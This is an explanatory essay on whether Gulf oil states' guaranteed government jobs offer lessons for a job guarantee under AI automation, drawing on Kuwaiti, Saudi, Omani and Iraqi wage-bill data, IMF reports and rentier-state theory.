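# Guaranteed Public Employment as a Response to Automation: The Evidence from Oil States

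## What is guaranteed public employment, and why look to oil states?

A public job guarantee is a commitment by the state, in law or in practice, to employ any citizen who wants a job. Its supporters have usually meant it for ordinary unemployment, such as that caused by recessions or by seasonal gaps in farm work. It could also be a response to automation. If artificial intelligence and robots took over most paid work, a state could still offer every citizen a salaried job, including jobs whose output nobody needs. No country has yet done this on a large scale in response to automation, but the Gulf oil monarchies have done something close to it for other reasons, and for long enough that economists can study the results. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain, which together form the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), have passed oil money to their citizens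 through government salaries for decades.

The phrase "job guarantee" covers several arrangements, and arguments about it go wrong when people confuse them. In the version most familiar to economists, the state offers useful public work at a low fixed wage to anyone who turns up, such as mending roads, digging irrigation channels or looking after the old. The wage is deliberately low so that people leave when a private employer offers more, and the program shrinks automatically as the economy recovers. India's rural employment law of 2005, which promised each rural household a hundred days of paid manual work a year, is a well-known but partial example.

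Make-work is paid work whose main purpose is to give someone a job or an income rather than to produce something needed. As a rough test, a post is make-work if the state could abolish it and keep paying the salary without anyone outside the office noticing.

Another form of guaranteed public employment is the civil-service post that a citizen receives as a share of the national wealth. It is permanent, it usually pays better than private work, and the main qualification is citizenship. Iraq is a clear example. It is outside the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) but depends on oil as the member states do. According to Ziad Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, the Iraqi government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays twice what the private sector does. Daoud regards this as a blunt and inefficient way to hand out oil income, not as payment for productive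 work.

A civil-service post can be make-work, but it need not be. Gulf ministries employ teachers and nurses whom the public would miss at once, along with many people whom it would not. Surplus public employment means government jobs beyond what the state needs to provide its services. A ministry that has 10,000 staff but could do its job with 6,000 has a surplus of 4,000, even though no one could identify which jobs those are. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi wrote that civil servants in the oil states usually saw their main duty as being available in the office during working hours, and gave the Arabic word for it, *al-dawam*.

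Pay matters as much as the usefulness of the work. A scheme that pays a basic wage attracts people who have no better offer. If it pays twice the private rate, it also attracts people who have other offers, and guaranteeing a job to everyone becomes far more expensive.

### Rent and the rentier state

Gulf states fund their promise of public jobs with rent, which in economics means income well above the cost of producing it. Beblawi starts from Adam Smith's observation that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high rent results from them. The owner of a rich mine or oil field can earn more without working harder.

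An example with invented but plausible figures shows how large oil rent can be. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and ship, including a normal profit for investors, and sells for $70. The remaining $60 is rent. A small country that exports two million barrels a day then collects about $44 billion of rent a year. If it has 1.5 million citizens, that is roughly $29,000 each, though few of them work in oil production. If the price falls to $40, the rent halves, even though the oil workers do the same work as before.

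Every economy contains some rent, but Beblawi reserves the term "rentier state" for cases that meet four conditions: rents predominate in the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people help generate them while everyone else distributes or spends them, and the government is the main recipient. Such a state gets most of its income from foreign rents rather than from taxing its own population. The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily fit this description. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue, and the oil sector accounted for 60 to 80% of GDP while employing 2 to 3% of the labor force. At the midpoints of both ranges, measured output per oil worker was about ninety times that of other workers, and very little of that gap had to do with skill.

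Beblawi stresses that the money comes from abroad. Rent paid within a country is a transfer between residents, and landlords who live on it still need productive tenants. Rent from abroad can sustain a whole economy without a strong productive sector. A government that taxes AI firms selling mostly to its own residents is therefore in a different position from one that sells oil to the world.

Beblawi's co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, made a related distinction between productive states, which have to draw their revenue from the domestic economy, and allocative states, which already have revenue and whose main economic task is to spend it. Their edited volume, *The Rentier State*, by Beblawi, Chatelus and Luciani, described the challenge for allocative states as building up domestic productive activity until it could supply more of the budget. Decades later, that has mostly not happened. Daoud,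 citing the International Monetary Fund, puts tax revenue in the Gulf at less than 5% of GDP, against about 25% in advanced economies.

Beblawi lists several ways the Gulf's allocative states directed wealth to their citizens. They bought land from citizens for far more than its market value. In many trades, they required foreigners to have a citizen sponsor, who took a cut. Kuwait set aside shares in new companies for each citizen, and people promptly began trading the entitlements. The government also became what Beblawi calls the "major and ultimate employer". Any citizen without private work could legitimately expect a government job, and most who wanted one got it.

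### The comparison with an automated economy

In most countries, a wage both pays a person for producing something and gives their household a share of what the country produces. If machines did nearly all the work, somebody would have to decide those shares another way. The Gulf states faced that decision decades ago because most of their output did not come from their citizens' labor. The money went to the government, which had to find a way to get it to people.

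In *How an AI utopia would work*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2019, Sami Mahroum drew a hopeful version of the parallel between oil states and automated economies. Mahroum argued that Western social contracts rest on capital, labor and the state, and that automation removes the labor. Arab states had a simpler arrangement, in which they nationalized natural resources, ran the major industries and distributed the surplus. Growing populations and shrinking resource revenue were straining it, but Mahroum argued that machines could sustain it by producing most goods and services at very low cost. Mahroum imagined publicly owned machines making generic drugs, food, clothes and housing, with private production the exception.

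Mahroum's proposal is about leisure, so it doesn't need a job guarantee. It also relies on a broad claim that Arab societies "work to live", for which Mahroum gives no data, and it assumes that the state will own the machines and share what they make. Mahroum responds briefly to doubts that governments would meet public demand, saying that machines running around the clock would have almost unlimited capacity. This addresses the supply of goods but not whether a government would choose to distribute them.

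Selma Khalil, then a student at Wellesley College, wrote in *Downsides to Universal Basic Income?*, for The Spoke, that Kuwait resembles an automated society with a universal basic income, because the average citizen lives well regardless of how he or she works. She reported that 70% of employed Kuwaitis worked for the government, with promotion by seniority and almost no risk of dismissal. Bryn Barnard, an artist who taught at an international school in Kuwait for five years, took up her comparison in *Kuwait*, for the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA). Barnard calls most of the guaranteed jobs sinecures whose main purpose is to transfer money from the state to citizens.

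Both essays are impressionistic, and Barnard's relies heavily on classroom anecdotes. They also blur the distinction between a basic income and guaranteed public employment. A basic income, or citizens' income, is an unconditional, regular cash payment to every adult citizen. A Kuwaiti government salary comes with a post, a grade and a superior, and people normally give it up if they take a full-time private job. Two countries could spend the same amount per person on the two systems and get quite different behavior.

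Barnard's version also uses migrant workers, rather than oil, as the human equivalent of robots. By his count, there are three migrants for every Kuwaiti, and they build, cook, teach and clean while citizens live on state support. Oil resembles AI because it brings in revenue with few workers, while migrant labor resembles AI because it is a cheap substitute for citizens in ordinary jobs. The Gulf had both at once, so it is hard to tell which caused a given result. Unlike robots, migrants also have interests of their own and wages to spend and send home.

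In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine read the same history as a warning. They argue that a state that depends on AI revenue, like one that depends on oil, would lose its financial reason to invest in its people. On that view, the Gulf states' generosity needs explaining, because many resource-rich governments have shared very little of their wealth with their citizens.

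### Saudization and Omanization are something else

Saudization and Omanization, two familiar terms in Gulf labor policy, refer mainly to nationalization quotas, not to job guarantees. These quotas require that citizens make up a share of a private firm's staff, or all the staff in some occupations. Governments introduced them because the state could not go on hiring everyone. Nitaqat, the Saudi system begun in 2011, grades firms by their share of Saudi staff and rewards or penalizes them accordingly. Quotas can also produce make-work, since a firm may well hire a citizen who has little to do, but the firm and its customers then pay for it, whereas the treasury pays under a public job guarantee. Evidence about quotas therefore shows what happens after a state tries to shift its promise of jobs to private firms.

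### Jobs lost to AI by late 2026

AI had not caused mass job loss in the United States by December 2026, though it may already be making it harder for young people to get a start. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026, found no economy-wide displacement. Since November 2022, employment had grown by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 6% across the sample. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed ones, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and they do not present it as a causal estimate. Employers blamed AI for only 1,265 job cuts in October, according to the outplacement firm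 Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They blamed it for 20,992 in November, bringing the year's total to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). Such counts depend on what companies choose to say, and they miss vacancies that companies leave unfilled. The official statistics for November are ambiguous too. Payrolls fell by 6,000, but unemployment still dipped to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). In October, economists at Goldman Sachs forecast worse to come, though they thought the layoffs would probably wait for a recession (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Some in Congress want to prepare before then, including the Senate Democrats behind a bill to expand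 unemployment benefits (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

### Three tests

A guarantee designed for mass automation would therefore address a problem that has not yet occurred, and the oil states' experience can help us judge it in three respects.

The main measure of whether a state can afford guaranteed public employment is its public wage bill, which is everything it spends on employees' pay and allowances, compared with its revenue in both good and bad years. Suppose the invented oil exporter employs 400,000 citizens at $40,000 each, for a wage bill of $16 billion. That uses a little over a third of the rent when oil is at $70, but nearly three quarters at $40, before any other public spending. The employees still expect to keep their jobs when the price falls.

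Guaranteed public employment can affect production. Well-paid public jobs can raise the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will take a job. This can cause crowding out, the loss of private employment that results when public jobs draw workers away or push up wages. Public jobs can also change what people choose to learn. An economy that still needs engineers loses output when an engineer sits idle in a ministry. If machines did the engineering better and more cheaply, that loss might be close to zero. Gulf findings about lost production could therefore hold during the transition to automation but weaken or disappear under full automation.

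Guaranteed public employment may affect politics. Beblawi thought that citizens who pay virtually no tax demand much less of a say in government. A state salary may make them demand even less, or it may give them a claim to income that no ruler dares to take away. The policy also divides citizens who hold secure government jobs from those who cannot get one. Migrants, who make up most of Kuwait's residents, rank below both groups, and the state has promised them no jobs.

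## How did oil states come to guarantee citizens government jobs?

The Gulf job guarantee grew out of ordinary hiring. As oil money arrived, the monarchies had to staff schools, clinics, police forces and ministries, and they wanted their own citizens in charge. *Arab Gulf States* (2014), by the political economist Steffen Hertog, reports that this expansion began in the years after the Second World War and accelerated with the oil boom that began in 1973. Saudi Arabia's version took shape in the 1950s and grew fastest in the 1970s. *Back to the 70s* (Hertog 2013) found its basic design unchanged four decades later.

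There were too few citizens, and too few with training, to build and run everything the governments were paying for. Firms therefore brought in workers, first from other Arab countries and then increasingly from South Asia. From the 1960s, governments tied each foreign worker to a local sponsor, usually the employer, whose consent the worker needed to change jobs. Citizens took jobs in the ministries, while private firms employed foreigners. By the time later generations of citizens might have joined the private sector, it relied on workers who accepted low pay and could not easily leave.

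Hertog (2014), writing for the Washington Post's Monkey Cage blog, argued that this bargain may have made sense in the 1970s, when populations were small and the state still needed people. Then the ministries filled up while young people kept leaving school. A job guarantee requires enough posts for the people born about twenty years earlier, and Gulf governments came to hire on that basis rather than by how many pupils, patients and permits their ministries handled. The change is hard to date exactly because, in a boom, the number of staff ministries need and the number of posts the guarantee requires rise together, and a new clerk may be useful as well as in need of a salary.

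The difference is much easier to see later. In September 2012, the year after uprisings spread across the Arab world, the Saudi cabinet announced that the government had hired 299,000 citizens that year. Hertog notes that this was about equal to the official increase in public employment over the previous decade. The amount of work the Saudi state needed done can hardly have grown that much in a year.

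### Why jobs and not cash?

An oil-rich government could have paid every citizen a dividend instead of providing jobs, but in the early years it needed staff and had little reason to consider this. By the time it had enough staff, there were several other reasons to prefer jobs.

One reason was competition with republics whose leaders preached Arab nationalism. Egypt, Syria and Algeria tried to guarantee government jobs to all their nationals, hoping to create a new middle class and push aside the old elites. Hertog (2017), in *The Political Economy of Distribution in the Middle East*, suggests that from the 1950s this put pressure on the region's kings and emirs to do the same. He points to Jordan, which is much poorer than the Gulf states but was at the center of the ideological contest and adopted similar policies. Morocco, a longer-established monarchy at the edge of the region, did much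 less.

The rivalry argument is plausible for Jordan, but it explains less about the Gulf than it first seems to. Brunei, Gabon, and Trinidad and Tobago also put large numbers of citizens on the state payroll, and none of them bordered an Arab nationalist republic. Very large rents per head may be enough to produce the policy in most places. Rivalry would then explain why some Arab governments adopted it without the money. Hertog offers the history only as preliminary remarks.

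A job also gives a ruler advantages that a cash payment does not. Employees have a superior, a grade and set hours, and Hertog argues that authoritarian leaders saw state employment as a better way to reshape and control society than unemployment benefits or income support. A ruler can also grant jobs as favors to particular people or their relatives, which isn't possible with a payment that every adult receives equally by right. Saudis sometimes got posts through well-connected intermediaries, but quite often the state selected them by their education and their place on a waiting list.

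Governments then found it easy to add posts but very hard to remove them, even after the original reasons for the policy had gone. By the 1980s, Nasser's Egypt no longer threatened any monarchy, but the oil states' ministries were still hiring.

### Kuwait: a guarantee without a legal right

English translations of Kuwait's 1962 constitution differ on how firmly the state must provide work. In Constitute's *Kuwait 1962 (reinst. 1992)* (1962), Article 41 gives every Kuwaiti the right to work and to choose an occupation, makes work a duty that dignity requires, and includes the sentence "The State shall make work available to citizens". This wording encourages the common assumption that the constitution guarantees every citizen a job. The translation on the legal database CYRILLA contains a much weaker promise, that the state will "endeavor" to make work available.

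The weaker reading of Article 41 is closer to what the drafters meant. The constitution's official explanatory memorandum, available online as ConstitutionNet's *المذكرة التفسيرية لدستور دولة الكويت*, says that an individual cannot use the article to compel the state to provide a job, because the state's obligation extends only as far as its means. It gives this as the reason the Arabic text has the state attend to the provision of work, instead of using the plainer phrase "the state provides work to citizens". Constitute's English translation is very close to the phrase the drafters avoided. The memorandum also limits the right to choose an occupation to private activity, such as trade or a craft, so civil servants get no say over the duties of their posts.

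Article 21 of Kuwait's constitution makes all natural resources the property of the state, so Kuwaitis own no personal share of the oil and have to receive any benefit from it through the government. Article 26 reserves public posts for citizens, except where the law allows otherwise. It also describes public office as a national service whose holders must aim at the public interest, a description that doesn't fit make-work jobs well.

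Kuwait therefore guarantees its citizens public jobs in practice, but its legal promise is qualified, so the government can make applicants wait longer without breaching any obligation that a citizen could enforce.

Kuwaitis who want a government post register with a central civil service agency, which nominates them to ministries and other public bodies. Officials can easily see from the registrations how many people are waiting and what they studied, but not whether a ministry has useful work for them.

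At the end of 2025, 441,200 Kuwaitis had jobs and 367,500 of them worked for the government, according to official statistics reported in the newspaper Al-Rai (الحطاب, 2026, *441.2 ألف موظف كويتي... ثلاثة أرباعهم في القطاع الحكومي*). That is 83%. The article gives 76%, but this seems to be the share of government staff who are Kuwaiti. The government figure excludes the armed forces, so the true proportion of Kuwaitis on the state payroll is probably higher.

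Only about 74,000 Kuwaitis worked in private jobs. In 2014, Hertog counted almost 60,000, or 20% of employed citizens, which implies a total of about 300,000. If the two counts cover the same kinds of worker, state jobs accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the growth in Kuwaiti employment between them. This happened even though Kuwait was the only Gulf state that permanently topped up the pay of citizens who worked for private firms.

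### How much of the employment is surplus?

Kuwait's civilian government employs 482,200 people, including foreigners, or about 16% of a total workforce of 3.04 million. Hertog puts the normal share of a country's nationals in public jobs at around 20%, so the Kuwaiti state is not obviously too big for the number of people who work in the country, and the 83% should not be read as a measure of overstaffing. The Kuwaiti state is unusual because it employs nearly all the working citizens, while foreigners do nearly all the other jobs.

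A state can employ an ordinary number of people and still have many more than it needs. Migrant workers often come without children, and they use public schools and welfare offices much less than citizens do, so a state that mainly serves citizens should need fewer staff than one that serves everybody. Finding the surplus would require comparing posts with workloads in each ministry, but much of the published case against Gulf bureaucracies rests on weaker evidence. Hertog, who thinks there are too many public employees across the Arab world, describes the evidence as anecdotal. Beblawi's remark about office hours is also anecdotal, since it came without attendance records to show how many officials were absent or idle.

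The closest thing to a measurement of surplus public employment is an estimate for Saudi Arabia. Hertog compared its spending on public salaries with that of countries without oil and estimated that perhaps half of it came from over-employment. Salaries and benefits took around 40% of Saudi government spending, against 15 to 30% in most rich countries. The method cannot separate overstaffing from overpayment, because a ministry that pays the right number of staff double spends as much on salaries as one with twice the staff it needs at normal pay. Half the salary spending could therefore be surplus even if far fewer than half the jobs are.

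### The scale across eleven countries

Hertog's wider comparison shows that the Gulf pattern has parallels in other high-rent countries, which he defines as developing countries with more than $3,000 of oil and gas rent per person a year. Eleven countries qualified: the six GCC states, Libya, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea, Brunei, and Trinidad and Tobago. He concedes that any threshold is arbitrary, but moving it to $2,000 or $4,000, or using averages over a longer period, made no material difference to the results.

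The restriction to developing countries matters more than the exact threshold because it excludes Norway, where oil revenues are very large but most people work for private employers. The comparison covers states that mostly received their oil money while their institutions were still being built, so it cannot show that high rents lead to mass public employment everywhere.

Ten of the eleven high-rent countries had usable employment data, and on average they had more than two citizens in public jobs for each one in a private job. The usual ratio, in both rich and poor countries, is one public employee to four or five private ones. Hertog concludes that a citizen's odds of public employment are about six to ten times higher in the high-rent countries than elsewhere.

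"Odds" here means the ratio of public to private jobs, not the chance of having a public one. In high-rent countries, odds of two to one mean that about 67% of working citizens are on the public payroll. Elsewhere, odds of one to four or five mean that 17 to 20% are. A working citizen of a high-rent country is therefore three or four times as likely to have a government job as a worker elsewhere.

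Countries also vary widely around the average. Bahrain had more citizens in private jobs than in public ones, while Kuwait, in the latest figures, had five citizens in public jobs for each one in a private job. Equatorial Guinea, the country without data, seems to have a small public sector because its rulers keep most of the oil money. High oil rents make it possible to employ every citizen, but rulers can choose not to share them.

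Hertog also looked at countries with mid-level rents, between $500 and $3,000 per person, and found that public employees never made up more than a third of the workforce. Iraq was in that group, but Daoud's more recent figure of about 40% would put it above that share. A government can evidently employ a large share of the workforce without being as rich as Kuwait.

### More guaranteed jobs, fewer people working

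Even in countries that offered everyone a job, many people neither worked nor looked for work. Hertog found that only 36 to 51% of citizens in the four Gulf monarchies with the highest rents were in the labor force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one, compared with a world average of 69%. Participation was 53% in Libya, 60% in Gabon and 61% in Trinidad and Tobago, though those figures cover all residents, not only citizens. Unemployment among citizens was also high in all but the richest of these countries.

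Recent data for Kuwait fit the old range. إبراهيم (2026), in *3 044 ملايين شخص في سوق العمل الكويتي بنهاية يونيو 2026*, reported 431,385 Kuwaitis in the labor market in mid-2026. Another article in the same newspaper, *901 8 ألف مواطن ومقيم خارج قوة العمل* (الأنباء, 2026), put the number of citizens outside the labor force at about 523,000. Together, these figures imply a participation rate of roughly 45%. The true rate should be somewhat higher, since the labor market data appear to leave out soldiers.

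The job guarantee cannot be the only reason Kuwaitis are outside the labor force. About 186,000 of those outside it are retired with an income, and others are studying or running a household. Oil wealth also lets a family live well on one salary, and some researchers link it to low employment among women in particular. A country that gave its citizens the same money in cash might have low participation too. Still, the guarantee gives people a specific reason to stay out of private work, the prospect of a better job from the state.

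Unemployment among Saudis has fallen. It was 6.4% in the first quarter of 2026, and 9% among Saudi women, according to The Middle East Observer's *Saudi Arabia Leads GCC into Next Phase of Workforce Nationalisation* (2026). Hertog's 2013 paper used an unemployment rate of about 10% and a participation rate of only 36%. The improvement followed years of pressure on private firms to hire citizens, so it does not show that the original guarantee had begun to work.

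### Waiting for a government post

Young people in the Gulf often spend years waiting between school and a state job, a period economists call "waithood". Simple arithmetic shows why a sensible person might wait, even though it can look like laziness.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a graduate can earn $1,500 a month in a private firm now or $3,000 a month in a ministry after two years of waiting without pay. Waiting costs the graduate $36,000 in lost wages. The ministry then pays $18,000 a year more than the firm would have, so the graduate recovers the loss after two years in the job and is better off from then on.

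Waiting for a government post can make financial sense even when the applicant might not get one. Suppose the wait takes five years of a thirty-year working life, and an unsuccessful applicant can still get the private job at the end. Taking the private job at once brings in $540,000 over the thirty years. Waiting brings in $900,000 if the applicant gets the post and $450,000 if not. Average earnings are the same for both choices when the chance of success is one in five. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher, and who can live on family money in the meantime, can expect to earn more by waiting.

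This helps to explain how a promise of jobs for all can coexist with high unemployment. If a government can no longer hire everyone but still hires a third of them, people will keep waiting for those jobs unless the gap in pay and conditions between government and private work also shrinks. People also want government jobs for reasons other than pay. Hertog reports that when Gallup asked people across the Arab world whether they would prefer to work for the government or a private employer if pay and conditions were similar, a majority in every country polled chose the government.

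Some people take a private job as a stopgap while they wait for a government one, although the calculation assumes they cannot work in the meantime. Hertog recounts that when Oman's government announced 35,000 new state jobs in February 2011, 37,000 Omanis reportedly resigned from private firms to try for one. The unemployment figures had understated the queue for public posts because many of the people in it had jobs.

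### Who was left out

All but the richest governments had to ration government jobs, which divided citizens into insiders who had one and outsiders who didn't. According to Hertog's comparison, the outsiders were usually young, female or both, because hiring policies favored older men. Across the Arab world, public jobs also tended to go to people with more schooling, who usually came from better-off families. Those families could also afford to support a son or daughter through a long wait for a job.

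Women are no longer outsiders in Kuwait's workforce. Of the Kuwaitis with jobs at the end of 2025, 251,300 were women and 189,900 were men, by الحطاب's figures, and women held 77% of the posts in education and 63% of those in health. Counting soldiers would narrow the gap, but where the state kept hiring on this scale, its jobs reached many women. Public employment does not inevitably exclude women; elsewhere they were excluded because of how governments rationed the posts.

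Hertog found that Saudi population growth had shut many people out of government jobs, and that young Saudis had generally benefited least from the system. Older Saudis had joined when the state was hiring quickly, and they kept their jobs. Pay was also very unequal among government employees, with regular salaries ranging from 3,000 to 42,000 riyals a month.

Hertog describes a public job as a "lumpy" good, because a person either gets one or does not. If oil revenue falls by a tenth, a government that pays a cash dividend can cut everyone's payment by a tenth, but one that has promised jobs will find it very hard to dismiss a tenth of its staff. Stopping hiring is much easier, and most of the loss then falls on people who are just leaving school.

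## Could oil states keep paying for the jobs?

A government that cannot easily dismiss its employees must pay them every year, whatever the price of oil. The wage bill grows because more citizens reach working age and existing employees expect raises. Suppose the citizen workforce grows by 3% a year, the state keeps employing the same share of it, and real pay (pay after inflation) rises by 2% a year. The real wage bill then grows by about 5% a year (1.03 × 1.02 = 1.0506) and doubles in about 14 years.

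The invented exporter from earlier collects $44 billion of rent when oil is at $70 a barrel and spends $16 billion of it on wages. If the rent stays level, wages use up all of it in the twenty-first year. At $40 a barrel, this happens in the seventh year. If real pay is frozen and only the workforce grows, wages don't use up the rent at $70 until the thirty-fifth year.

Oil rent does not necessarily keep pace with the public payroll, because it depends on the price of oil and the number of barrels sold, not on how many students leave school. In Kuwait, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects government salaries to grow much faster than oil revenue. Its *Kuwait Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation*, completed in February 2026, projects that government oil revenue will rise from 19.4 billion dinars in the 2024/25 fiscal year to 19.9 billion in 2031/32, while the budget's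 salary line will rise from 9.7 billion to 12.6 billion, an increase of 30%.

### Booms, busts and the break-even price

When oil prices are high, a finance minister who refuses to hire has to justify it, because people can see that the government has money. New staff get permanent contracts. When prices fall, the government can easily postpone building a road or a power station, but it still owes salaries every month.

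Kuwait's oil revenue fell by 27% between 2022/23 and 2024/25, while its spending on public salaries rose by 14%. Capital spending, already small, fell by about a quarter. The IMF's *Saudi Arabia 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) projected that Saudi oil revenue would fall from 857 billion riyals in 2022 to 608 billion in 2025, while government employees' pay would rise from 513 billion to 568 billion. Pay would then equal 93% of oil revenue, up from 60% in 2022.

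Pay can also rise without a government-wide decision to raise it. Kuwait has not revised basic civil service pay for decades, but it has about 20 pay scales and 60 kinds of allowance. Ministries set the allowances themselves, with little oversight from the finance ministry, and allowances now make up as much as 70% of salaries.

Economists often summarize an oil state's position by its fiscal break-even price, the price of oil at which the government's revenue equals its spending. It is calculated by subtracting non-oil revenue from total spending, then dividing by the revenue that each dollar on the oil price brings in. For Saudi Arabia in 2025, the IMF projected spending of 1,323 billion riyals and non-oil revenue of 526 billion, which left about 797 billion for oil to cover. At a price of $70.30, oil would bring in 608 billion, or roughly 8.65 billion riyals per dollar. Assuming that oil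 revenue moves in proportion to the price, the budget would have balanced at about $92 a barrel, with salaries accounting for $66 of that.

A break-even price is a rough guide. It assumes a fixed volume of exports and leaves out savings, so a state with a huge fund and a state with none can have the same break-even price. It also changes whenever the government changes its spending plans. It is useful here because it shows how hiring in a good year raises the oil price the country needs in every later year.

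### What the wage bills cost

Countries count wages differently, so comparisons need care. Kuwait's salary line came to 19.8% of GDP in 2024/25, but the IMF puts the full wage bill, including allowances, at over 31%, the highest in the GCC and among the highest in the world. The IMF's January 2026 report on Oman measures wages as a share of GDP outside oil and gas. It lists defense separately, and the defense figure, which presumably includes soldiers' pay, is nearly as large as the wage bill. *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf* (Hertog 2023) puts Bahrain's 2021 wage bill at 1.4 billion dinars, more than half of which went to the army, the police and the national guard.

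| Country and year | Share of GDP | Share of government spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 12.1% | 41% | IMF |
| Kuwait, 2024/25, salary line only | 19.8% | 42% | IMF |
| Kuwait, 2024/25, with allowances | over 31% | about 65% | IMF |
| Oman, 2024, civilian | roughly 9% (13.4% of non-oil GDP) | 33%, before interest | IMF |
| Bahrain, 2021 | roughly 9 to 10% | 39.5% | Hertog |

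Several of these figures are estimates. The figure for Oman as a share of total GDP is based on the assumption that oil and gas make up about a third of the economy, and Kuwait's 65% is based on the assumption that all the allowances are included in the same spending total as the salary line.

Salaries can also fall as a share of GDP while the salary bill grows, which makes the problem look as if it is easing. In 2022/23, when oil prices were very high, Kuwait's spending on salaries rose by half a billion dinars but fell from 16.8% to 15.5% of GDP because GDP had jumped. Salaries as a share of government spending are a steadier measure. Saudi salaries took around 40% of the budget when Hertog wrote about them in 2013, and they take almost exactly that now, after a decade of reform and several swings in the oil price.

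IMF staff also estimated that if Kuwait kept hiring at its current pace, its full wage bill would reach 45% of GDP by 2050. To reach that level, the wage bill would have to outgrow the economy by only about 1.5% a year, far less than the 5% assumed in the doubling example.

### Which states still hire

Hertog divides the six monarchies by oil income per citizen. In Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less, young people have lost the job guarantee their parents had. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates can still afford one, though he expects them to face the same problem eventually.

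The first three governments stopped matching their hiring to the number of people looking for work, but they kept hiring. According to the IMF, the number of Saudi men in public jobs grew by 12% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2024, and the number of Saudi women by 26%. *Labor Market Dynamics in Oman* (Tabti and Troug, 2025) reports that public employment of Omani citizens grew by 12% between 2013 and 2019 and by another 8% between 2020 and 2023.

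Tabti and Troug, two IMF economists, write that hiring all of Oman's new workers into government is "no longer a feasible option". About 550,000 Omanis will reach working age by 2032, and the economists calculate that around 220,000 of them will need new jobs. From 2013 to 2019 the country created about 103,000 jobs for its citizens, only some 20,000 of them in government. To employ all 220,000, the government would have to hire at several times its former rate.

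Even Kuwait has slowed its government hiring. In 2024, for the first time in a decade, more of the new jobs that Kuwaitis took were in private firms than in government, because the state hired less and many employees retired. One year is weak evidence of a trend. The IMF wants to make the slowdown permanent by limiting recruitment to replacing people who retire, and by keeping raises below inflation until the gap with private pay narrows.

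### Saudi Arabia cuts allowances, then restores them

The best-known attempt to cut Gulf civil servants' pay lasted seven months. Oil had fallen from over $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016, and the Saudi government ran a deficit of 367 billion riyals in 2015, about $98 billion. In September 2016 it cut ministers' salaries by 20%, froze annual raises for other staff and cancelled or reduced many of their bonuses and allowances, which could make up almost a third of a public employee's income.

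The state also saved money by changing the calendar it used to pay salaries. It had paid them monthly by the Islamic lunar calendar, whose year has about 354 days. From October it used the solar calendar, so twelve monthly salaries covered 365 days. This cut annual pay by 3% without changing the monthly salary.

In April 2017 King Salman restored the allowances. Officials said the finances had improved, and the first-quarter deficit, at 26 billion riyals, was less than half the forecast. But oil was only a little above $50 a barrel, far below the price needed to balance the budget, and activists had been calling online for demonstrations that week. In June the government also ordered back pay for the allowances staff had missed, which wiped out much of what the cut had saved.

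In January 2018 the Saudi government introduced a 5% value-added tax and raised fuel prices. Within days the king gave state employees a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals a month. Officials estimated that it would cost around 50 billion riyals a year, or about a tenth of the wage bill. The government ended the allowance in June 2020, after oil prices had collapsed again and shortly before it tripled the tax.

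Since then Saudi Arabia has relied on slower methods. It offers staff money to leave early, leaves some vacancies unfilled, and has standardized promotions and bonuses. The IMF projected that the wage bill would rise only from 562 billion riyals in 2024 to 597 billion in 2030, about 1% a year. With inflation at 2%, that is a real cut of roughly 6%, and it would bring the wage bill down from 12.1% to 10% of GDP. This may not happen, because it requires six years of restraint and the last visible pay cut lasted only seven months. Inflation does make restraint easier, since the government can reduce real pay without announcing lower salaries.

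### Oman's adjustment after 2020

Oman was less able to reverse austerity measures. Its public debt rose from about 5% of GDP in 2014 to nearly 70% in 2020, and it had much smaller savings than its richer neighbors. In 2020 the new sultan, Haitham bin Tariq, approved a medium-term plan to close the deficit. The government told ministries to retire at least 70% of employees who had served thirty years or more, introduced a 5% value-added tax in April 2021, and began raising electricity and water prices.

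Oman made a concession after young people protested over unemployment in May 2021, when the sultan promised up to 32,000 jobs, including government posts. But it did not abandon the plan. By September 2025 debt was down to 36.1% of GDP, and the IMF expected civilian wages to fall from 13.6% of non-oil GDP in 2025 to 12.9% in 2026. Oman has also passed a personal income tax, the first in the GCC, which will start in 2028 and raise only about 0.3% of non-oil GDP at first.

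Some of Oman's improvement may have come from the strong recovery in oil prices in 2021 and 2022 rather than from discipline. But Oman used much of the windfall to repay debt, where an earlier government might have used it to hire. As a result, the IMF projected that the 2026 budget would roughly break even, with a surplus of 0.1% of GDP, with Omani oil at $62.10 a barrel. The adjustment made Oman much safer, but its budget still depends on oil. IMF staff estimated that if the price fell to $40 for a year, the budget would swing to a deficit of 7.3% of GDP.

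### Iraq hires with far less oil per person

Iraq has tried something close to the Gulf policy with far less oil money per person. It exports more than twice as much oil as Kuwait, but it has about 46 million people, while Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens. In 2024, oil exports were worth about $45,000 per Kuwaiti citizen and $2,000 per Iraqi.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the parties that shared power each controlled ministries and filled them with supporters, while the army and police grew to fight successive insurgencies. The public payroll grew from around a million people in the first years afterward to more than four million by 2023. The budget parliament passed that year set aside about 60 trillion dinars (roughly $46 billion) for salaries and provided for several hundred thousand more employees, many of them already working on temporary contracts.

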